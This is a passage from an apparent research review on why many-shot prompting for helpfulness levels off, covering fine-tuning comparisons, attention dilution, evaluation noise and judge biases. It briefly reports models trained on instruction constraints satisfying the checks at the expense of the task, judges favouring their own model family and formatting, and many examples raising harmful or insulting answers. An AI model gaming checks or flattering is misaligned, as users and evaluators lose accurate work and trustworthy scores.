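None of these experiments on breadth measured general helpfulness. *RIDE* names the limited variety of its candidate examples as a weakness and leaves a broader set to future work. A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, could compare 30 examples from one MT-Bench category with 30 spread over all eight, then repeat the comparison with 100 and 250. If mismatch in content causes the plateau, scores with the broad set should keep rising after scores with the narrow set have stopped.

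## Is the limit in the examples or in learning from a prompt?

When a score stops rising, either the extra examples contain nothing new or the model cannot learn what they contain from a prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples helps separate these possibilities. If fine-tuning makes the model more helpful than a prompt with the same 250 examples does, the examples contain something the model did not learn from the prompt.

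### Fine-tuning on the same data

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their two base models on 3 to 4,000 examples from SkillMix, which they had also used in prompts. They repeated the runs with different random selections, five times for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and three for Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench.

With Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost the same first-answer scores up to 50 examples. Prompting had stopped improving by about 30, so fine-tuning must also have been nearly flat between 30 and 50. Fine-tuning improved with more than 50 examples, but the context window was full by then, so it is unknown whether a longer prompt would have matched it.

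With Llama, prompting did better than fine-tuning from 3 to 30 examples. Prompting scored best with 20 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning matched or beat that score only with 2,000 or 4,000, not with 100, 300 or 1,000. Llama gained nothing from more than 30 examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning on a few hundred gave no evidence that there was more to learn from them.

The full SkillMix dataset therefore contains more to learn than a prompt of 30 examples conveys. But with the same small number of examples, prompting and fine-tuning work about equally well, at least for first answers. Both methods scored lower when the examples came from Evol-Instruct, so the quality of the examples limits both.

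The training settings complicate the comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained for 6 passes over the data with up to 300 examples and for 15 passes with 1,000 or more, so part of the improvement at the larger sizes may come from longer training. Six passes may also have been too few for Llama. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that, on artificial grammars, the Llama-3 family typically needed 37 passes to reach its best result, compared with 7.5 for Llama-2.

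Ghosh and colleagues tested how well models learn new grammars, which build strings of symbols, such as digits, from nested rules. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 sample strings, either as training data or in the prompt. Each model then had to give new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one wrong, missing or added symbol. The score was the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random correct string above a random faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

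Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78 and the Llama-3 family 0.59. In most models, the advantage of fine-tuning grew with the number of strings. The strings contained information that the models did not learn from the prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two weakest models at learning a grammar from a prompt, yet it is the model that did better with prompting than with fine-tuning when given small sets of helpful answers. This suggests that the helpful answers mostly brought out something the model already knew.

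*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on mathematics problems. Prompting with three examples worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse.

The balance is different for personal preferences, which a model cannot know in advance. Thonet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 50 of a user's choices helped more than putting the same choices in the prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore get more out of a small set of examples than prompting can when the examples contain information new to the model.

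Fine-tuning also has a clear advantage on follow-up questions. As Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral on more examples, its second answers came to score nearly as high as those of the official tuned version, whereas adding the same kind of examples to the prompt had made them worse. A likely reason is that a fine-tuned model's prompt contains only the conversation, without the single-turn examples.

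This advantage does not hold for every kind of mismatch. When Ghosh and colleagues tested their models on altered versions of a grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the version closest to the original.

### What each method changes in an answer

When Zhao and colleagues compared next-token probabilities, the URIAL prompt affected only the first few tokens of an answer, while fine-tuning affected the whole answer. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far apart two probability distributions are:

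KL = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to the next token x, and the sum covers every possible token. The result is zero if the models agree on every token's probability. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives each 50%, the result is about 0.37.

The researchers compared the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 with three variants, one using the URIAL prompt, one fine-tuned on 3 SkillMix examples and one fine-tuned on all 4,000. At each position in 25 SkillMix answers, the base model and the variant each predicted the next token, and the researchers recorded the divergence between the two predictions. They then gave both models the answer's actual next token before the next prediction.

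The divergence was larger on average with fine-tuning than with URIAL, and larger after training on 4,000 examples than after training on 3.

The test may understate the effect of the prompt, because the base model also received the opening of a good answer. When a model writes its own answer, a small early difference can lead to a very different text. The prompt also had only three examples, so the test does not show what 50 or 250 would change.

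A larger change in a model's probabilities does not necessarily improve its answers. Fine-tuning on three examples moved Mistral's probabilities much further than URIAL did, but the first answers scored about the same. The divergence for the model trained on 4,000 examples may also be inflated, because its training data included the 25 test answers.

### How attention could cause a plateau

Upasani and colleagues suggest that the plateau comes from the way attention works. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain their results on Banking77. It depends on how attention combines information:

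1. For each token in the prompt, the model stores a key, which helps it find the token, and a value, which holds the information to pass on.
2. At the position where it is writing, the model compares a query with every key. Each comparison gives a score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%.
4. The model averages the values, weighting each one by its share.

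Another example can affect the answer only by shifting these averages. If all examples had equal weight, the 11th would contribute 1/11 of the average and the 251st would contribute 1/251. A new example that resembled the earlier ones would hardly shift the average at all. Upasani and colleagues propose that once the prompt has enough examples to identify the task, most further ones are redundant in this way, so the gains shrink.

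They add that competition for attention may lower performance in very long prompts. This effect, often called attention dilution, needs a further condition. When examples agree, dividing attention among them loses little, because the average of similar values is still similar. Dilution does harm when the model needs one particular item and other items with different content take away its share. That share is

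share = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j))

where s is the score of the needed item and s_j are the scores of all the others. The table shows the share when every competing item has a score of 0.

| Competing items | Needed item scores 3 | Needed item scores 5 | Needed item scores 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 13% | 52% |

An item that stands out clearly can receive most of the attention among a hundred others and about half among a thousand. This may be why classification can benefit from very long prompts, since a message about a lost card closely matches other messages about lost cards. A request for general advice may have no close match, and attention would then spread more evenly over the examples.

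In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested dilution by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asking for the code. With neutral filler, such as random numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When Liu instead filled the same space with statements in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

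Across five open models with up to 3 billion parameters, the attention left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the right answer's probability fell, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the experiment shows that attention predicts the drop but not that it causes it.

Nearly all the harm came from statements that contradicted the right one. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though the other statements had the same form. If the same holds for examples of helpful answers, dilution is a weak explanation for a plateau at 30 examples, because good answers to different requests seldom contradict one another. Redundancy fits the plateau better, but it would mean that part of the limit is in the examples.

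Models can also learn to concentrate their attention better. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reports that accuracy and attention on the target fell as the context grew, and a short round of training at test time counteracted both declines. *FocuSFT* (2026), a modified fine-tuning method, raised the share of attention on the content of a 4,096-token sample from 13.5% to 41.4%.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a correction that sharpens attention as the text gets longer, which largely restored a model's ability to find facts in 32,000 tokens. But another design in the study performed poorly even though its attention stayed equally concentrated at every length, so diluted attention does not explain every failure.

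### Declines in very long prompts

Some models get worse when the prompt is very long. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* reports a test of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, built for contexts of a million tokens. Performance dropped sharply when the prompt contained more than 900 mathematics examples, in a test that went up to 1,300. In the Banking77 tests by Upasani and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama also did worse with the largest prompt.

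*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that additional demonstrations improved reasoning at first but eventually made it worse than with none. The researchers conclude that length alone can cause such a drop. Liu's results with neutral text seem to contradict this, but they came from a fact-lookup task, and reasoning may be more sensitive to length than lookup is. In a separate test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Liu found that blank padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens.

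Lookup also becomes harder when the question and the relevant sentence share no words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews such tests and describes one in which 11 of 13 models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy at 32,000 tokens. All 13 had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, so a model may not use text well even when it fits in the window.

The number of separate demands in a prompt also matters. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. This is not a limit on the number of examples, because examples of good answers do not each add a rule.

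A longer context can still help a strong model. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 42 agent tasks lasting up to 12 hours. The version with a million-token context scored 5.8 points higher than the 200,000-token version after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The extra context mostly holds more of the agent's own earlier work, so the result does not show that more worked examples would help.

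### Training a model to use more examples

In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the plateau for one type of task, predicting labels from rows of data, by training the same model further. More training should not have this effect if the design of attention sets a fixed limit.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra training on about 3 million artificial tasks. For each task, a program generated a table from a randomly chosen system of causes and effects. The model saw up to 1,024 labeled rows and had to predict the labels of 50 more. Early in training, they used only rows that a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, had labeled correctly, which gave the model clearer patterns to start from.

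They then tested the model, MachineLearningLM, on about 30 real datasets from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare. They removed the column names so no model could rely on general knowledge of the subject. The random forest in the table learned each task from the same number of labeled rows.

| Labeled rows | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | Gain from 8 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MachineLearningLM | 58.4% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% | 16.9 |
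| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.8% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.8% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 4.7 |
| o3-mini | 57.0% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 58.8% | 1.8 |
| Random forest | 59.1% | 68.0% | 74.3% | 77.7% | 18.6 |

The additional rows contained useful information, since the random forest gained 18.6 points from them. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, used little of that information. On these tasks, the limit was therefore in how the models learned from the prompt, and extra training removed much of that limit without a new architecture. MachineLearningLM also kept its general knowledge, scoring 75.4% on MMLU with 50 examples.

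Its gains still shrank as the prompt grew, from 4.7 points between 8 and 16 rows to 1.0 between 256 and 512. Dong and colleagues combined its predictions over five different orderings of the examples, which may explain part of its lead.

The result may not carry over to open-ended helpfulness. Each row has one right label, and with the column names removed, the models had to learn almost everything from the examples. Helpfulness also has no equivalent of the random forest for measuring how much a model could learn from 250 good answers. Fine-tuning is the closest substitute, and with a few hundred examples it did not do better than Llama's best prompt.

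How a model learns to use examples also affects what it can do with them later. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports on four open models trained with examples in their prompts, for translation and for turning questions into database queries or other formal code. Models trained with random examples gained little from closely related ones. Models trained with similar examples did worse when no close match was available and were more likely to copy from the prompt. Mixing the two kinds of example in training avoided both problems. So a model whose gains level off early may have had little practice in learning from varied examples, but these experiments did not cover general helpfulness.

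### More data for newer models

Newer and stronger models can also stop benefiting from more data in the prompt. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict whether fine-tuning another model on a given dataset would cause a particular misbehavior, such as flattering users. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 each read 50, 100, 200 or 350 rows of the dataset before giving a probability.

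The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Both models did best with 100 rows (0.083 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.105 for Opus 4.6) and slightly worse with 200 and 350 rows. The comparison covers 136 cases from only two datasets, so the small decline could be noise.

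These rows are the material the model has to judge, not solved examples of forecasting, and 100 rows may already show what the dataset is like. The plateau could therefore come from the data rather than from a limit on how much the models can use.

Another test by Chen and colleagues supports that reading. They added a table showing how weaker models had behaved after training on the same dataset. This raised the AUC across three leading models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, so the models could still use additional information of a different kind. The gains from the table also leveled off early, with most of the improvement coming from the first weaker model's result and no further benefit from adding more than about seven.

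## Can the judge see further improvement?

Answers may still be improving after their scores level off. The scores may already be at the top of the scale, or the ratings may be too coarse and noisy to show small gains. The judge may also reward length and polish that the first few examples already supplied.

### How a judge produces the scores

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates one answer at a time and reads the whole conversation when it rates a follow-up answer. The full MT-Bench score averages 160 ratings, while the first-answer score averages only 80. Zheng and colleagues warn that rating one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between models.

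They also had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4's ratings of first answers agreed with a person's choice 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very different ones.

Prompts with 30 and 250 examples probably produce answers of similar quality. Suppose people would prefer the longer prompt's answers 55% of the time, and the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, with random errors. The judge would then prefer the longer prompt's answers only 52% of the time (0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45%). Detecting this smaller preference would take about six times as many comparisons as it would with human raters.

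On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo reads the tested model's answer and its own in random order, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 requests. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected it for length by fitting a formula with three terms:

log odds of winning = model + φ · tanh(d/s) + request

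The first term reflects the model's quality and the last the request's difficulty. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length counts for less once an answer is already much longer. Setting the middle term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

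When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. But it adjusts only for length, so a preference for lists or headings can still affect the result.

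### Is there room above the plateau?

The AlpacaEval scores of the prompted base models leveled off near 15%. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports length-controlled win rates of 22% to 33% for versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, 39% to 52% for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and up to 74% for Gemma 2 9B. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports rates from 42% to 73% for small tuned models. These models had extra training on preferences between answers, which may have taught them to please judges as well as to help users. Even so, the judge can clearly give models of this size much higher scores than 15%.

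MT-Bench also left room for higher scores. The same judge scored the official tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B higher than the base model with any of the tested prompts, and its scores rose with a single well-chosen example.

A score ceiling may still have hidden progress on some topics, such as humanities, where Llama with URIAL already scored close to the maximum, but it cannot explain the plateau in the overall scores.

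### What 80 questions can resolve

The standard error shows how much an average would typically vary if researchers drew a new set of similar questions. For n independent questions whose scores have a standard deviation of s, it is

SE = s / √n

If MT-Bench scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for 80 questions is 2/√80, or about 0.22. A gain of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from noise. The actual standard deviation is probably higher than 2, because Llama's averages for the eight topics have a standard deviation of about 2 before counting differences within each topic.

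Comparing two prompts adds the uncertainty of both averages. But if both prompts answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and part of the noise cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analyzing the difference on each question, which is called a paired comparison. If the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference is

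SE = s · √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

The table applies this formula with s = 2. The smallest clear gain is 1.96 standard errors, the usual margin for 95% confidence.

| Comparison | SE, 80 questions | Smallest clear gain | SE, 805 questions | Smallest clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

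A gain of 0.1 would be clear only with both 805 questions and strongly correlated scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly concludes that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. The averages Zhao and colleagues published do not show how strongly the scores for different prompts were correlated, so it is uncertain how small a difference their curves can show.

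A weak first answer can make the follow-up answer worse, so rating both answers for 80 questions does not give 160 independent ratings. Miller recommends treating such related questions as a cluster. In one reading-comprehension test, clustering made the standard error three times as large.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the small differences between repeated runs of the same prompt to fluctuations in the ratings from GPT-4, the judge. For the tuned Mistral model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.06 to 0.08 points, both with no examples and with the full URIAL prompt. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.1, even on the same questions. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise.

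The standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are also 40% to 60% too small, according to Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

An AlpacaEval win rate of 15% over 805 requests has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if each comparison is a simple win or loss. If the results from two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, a gain of less than about 2.5 points could be noise. Llama's win rate rose by only 0.4 points between 10 and 50 examples, which is too little to tell whether improvement stopped or continued slowly.

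*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) measured how well several tests separate 20 leading models of the time by counting the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, the length-controlled AlpacaEval separated 83.2%, and the paper's own test of 500 difficult requests, Arena-Hard-Auto, separated 87.4%. MT-Bench may do better with weaker models, since the leading ones score near the top of its scale. Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a stricter standard than a paired comparison. Still, the AlpacaEval plateau is better evidence than the MT-Bench one, though it extends only to 50 examples.

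These calculations also suggest that, with a correlation of 0.8, MT-Bench could easily have missed a gain of up to 0.28 points. But Llama's best score with random examples was at least about 0.66 points below that of its tuned version, so a rise large enough to close the gap should have been visible, even if a slow one was not.

### Coarse and compressed ratings

Some problems with the ratings would remain even with more questions. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open judges rate answers to 5,000 requests, repeating each rating ten times with random sampling. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, while some others did so only 40% to 50% of the time.

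Most ratings were near the top of the scale. For each request, GPT-4 judged one of two answers to be better. On a 10-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated that answer higher in 61.2% of cases and rated the two equally in another 27.1%. On a 5-point scale, it rated them equally in 42.5%.

A small improvement can still raise the average rating when most ratings are tied. If many answers get slightly better, a few will move from 7 to 8. But the change in the average then depends on those few answers and on random changes in the judge's ratings.

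Judges can also compress the scale, so that a difference in quality produces too small a difference in ratings. Several studies of writing assessment have measured this effect:

- In a test of traits such as grammar and cohesion, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges' ratings rose by 0.29 to 0.44 levels for each level in the human label. One human rater's score rose by 0.50 levels for each level in another's.
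- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes 12 judges grading essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human grade and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

If a judge of helpful answers reported only 40% of the real difference between them, a gain of 0.25 points would appear as 0.1. Judges may also overstate differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked two kinds of code much as one human rater did but reported a gap 2.8 times as large. That comparison covered only 20 pairs, and the human, rather than the judge, could have misjudged the gap.

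### Length and polish

Some judges strongly prefer answers that look better organized. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in markdown with formatting such as headings and bullet points, and the other in plain prose. Other pairs matched a short answer with one about 2.8 times as long, whose extra text should not have made it better. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one. A judge with no preference would score 0.

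| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Every judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, but two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. Easier reading may therefore not fully explain the judges' preference. The judges did detect missing content, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the other was cut short.

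People often prefer longer answers too, so a fair test of a judge compares its preference with theirs. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of the cases where people called a tie but it picked a winner. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers more than people did, while two smaller models favored them slightly less.

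These preferences could explain why the first few examples raise helpfulness scores so quickly. URIAL's answers are polished in this way, and the SkillMix answers that Zhao and colleagues print have headings and detailed steps. A base model can copy these features from one or two examples. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, and GPT-4 models judged the results. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favor answers from their own model families, even after a correction for length. Answers that imitate GPT-4 Turbo may benefit from the same preference. But Dubois and colleagues found that this bias was often smaller than the differences between models.

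Zheng and colleagues provide an example of a judge's score leveling off while another measure keeps rising. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on different amounts of conversation data and tested it on MT-Bench and on the MMLU exam:

| Training data | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 4.8 million tokens, selected for quality | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| 184 million tokens | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| 370 million tokens | 6.00 | 47.1 |

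About 3,000 selected conversations were enough for nearly the full gain on MT-Bench, but the MMLU score rose another 10 points with more data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can quickly learn a style GPT-4 prefers from a small, high-quality dataset. The result shows that a model can learn substantially more while its MT-Bench score barely changes. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 overlooked better answers, because the extra knowledge may not have mattered for MT-Bench's 80 conversations.

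A bonus for polish cannot cause a plateau by itself, because improvements in accuracy or relevance could still raise the score once every answer has the preferred style. For the score to plateau despite those improvements, they would have to be too small for the test to detect, or the judge would have to give them too little weight.

The order of the answers can also affect a comparison. Soumik found almost no preference for the first answer, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of the repeated judgments on 72% of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini. The test design probably explains much of the disagreement, because Soumik used identical answers and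 allowed ties, while the summary judges had to choose a winner. Position bias cannot affect MT-Bench ratings of single answers, and AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which turns the bias mostly into noise.

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 to 2026, while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored the helpfulness curves, so the size of each bias may have been different in the helpfulness experiments. Better judging procedures can help. When Soumik had judges reason through a set of criteria and compared the answers in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points. The best judge still agreed with people only 71% of the time, counting ties.

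### Answers that a program can check

Some tests of instruction following use a program instead of a judge to check the answers. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones, IFEval and IFBench. IFEval has 541 requests with one to three constraints each, and IFBench has 300 with other kinds of constraints. Polished style doesn't earn credit on either test unless a constraint requires it.

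Neither score measures performance on the main task, so an answer can stay within a word limit and still be useless. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on such constraints often led models to satisfy the checks at the expense of the task.

Their own test, LIFT-Bench, has a model write a document and checks each requirement separately. A program checks requirements such as how often a word appears, and a judge decides whether the text contains the required content. The judge's decisions had an F1 score of 0.73 against human ones, so this test is also noisy. But yes-or-no decisions about specific requirements should be less affected by a general preference for polish than one overall rating. Recent models can also still improve on the test, since none of the 17 tested scored above 0.85 out of 1 on either set of tasks without an outline.

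Nobody appears to have published how scores on these tests change as a prompt grows to dozens or hundreds of examples of general helpfulness. The nearest evidence comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose best IFEval score for Olmo3-7B required far more information than a short prompt holds. This suggests that judges are not the only limit on what prompting can achieve. But the experiment measured how much information a given score requires, so it does not show where a many-shot curve would level off.

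### Two behaviors on two scales

Researchers have often measured suppressed behaviors by probability or negative log-likelihood (NLL), but helpfulness by a judge's opinion of a whole written answer. A probability can change before the written answers do, and measuring it avoids the noise from sampling answers. Suppose that going from 64 to 256 examples raises the probability of a target answer from 22.3% to 28.7%, as in the earlier illustration of the power law. Reading the probability from the model shows this change directly. A researcher who instead sampled one answer to each of 80 questions would expect about 18 target answers before the change and 23 after. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5, so sampling noise could easily hide the improvement.

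Differences in measurement may therefore explain part of the contrast between the two curves. They cannot explain all of it, because harmful answers and insults also became much more common in tests where a judge classified written answers. That judge only had to decide whether an answer was appropriate, which is easier than deciding whether a good answer has become slightly better.

The table shows which measurements exist for prompts with many examples.

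| Behavior | Probability of chosen answers | Judge's opinion of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed behaviors | Several curves, up to 256 examples | Appropriate or inappropriate, but apparently no ratings of quality |
| Open-ended helpfulness | Apparently no curve | Ratings up to 250 examples, win rates up to 50 |

Zhao and colleagues' comparison of next-token probabilities is the closest published measurement for the empty cell, but it tested a prompt with only three examples.

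A direct test would measure both behaviors on both scales, using the same model and the same numbers of examples. For helpfulness, researchers could record the NLL of good answers to new requests. A fall in NLL would not be enough to show improvement, because the model might only be learning the favorite phrases of whoever wrote the examples. They could reduce this problem by using answers from several other writers and comparing a better and a worse answer of similar length and style:

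margin(n) = log p(better answer | n examples) − log p(worse answer | n examples)

If the margin kept growing after the judge's scores leveled off, the model would still be learning to favor better answers. A flat margin would suggest that it had stopped learning to do so, at least for the chosen pairs. For suppressed behaviors, the judge would rate the quality of the written answers from 1 to 10, for example how well an insult imitates those in the prompt. If those ratings also leveled off after 10 to 30 examples while the NLL kept falling, much of the contrast between the two behaviors would come from measuring them differently.

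The judge's ratings could be finer too. Girrbach and colleagues averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. If a better answer changes those probabilities to 52% and 48%, the score rises to 7.48, although the most likely rating is still 7. These weighted ratings generally matched or improved on ordinary ones for picking the better of two answers.

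The researchers would also need to check that the test can detect a small gain. They could replace a tenth of the answers from a prompted base model with answers from its tuned version, then see whether the score rises by about a tenth of the gap between the two models' scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method that includes known differences like this one and comparisons with no difference. The method also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. Using it to study many-shot prompting would let researchers say how large a further gain they had ruled out.
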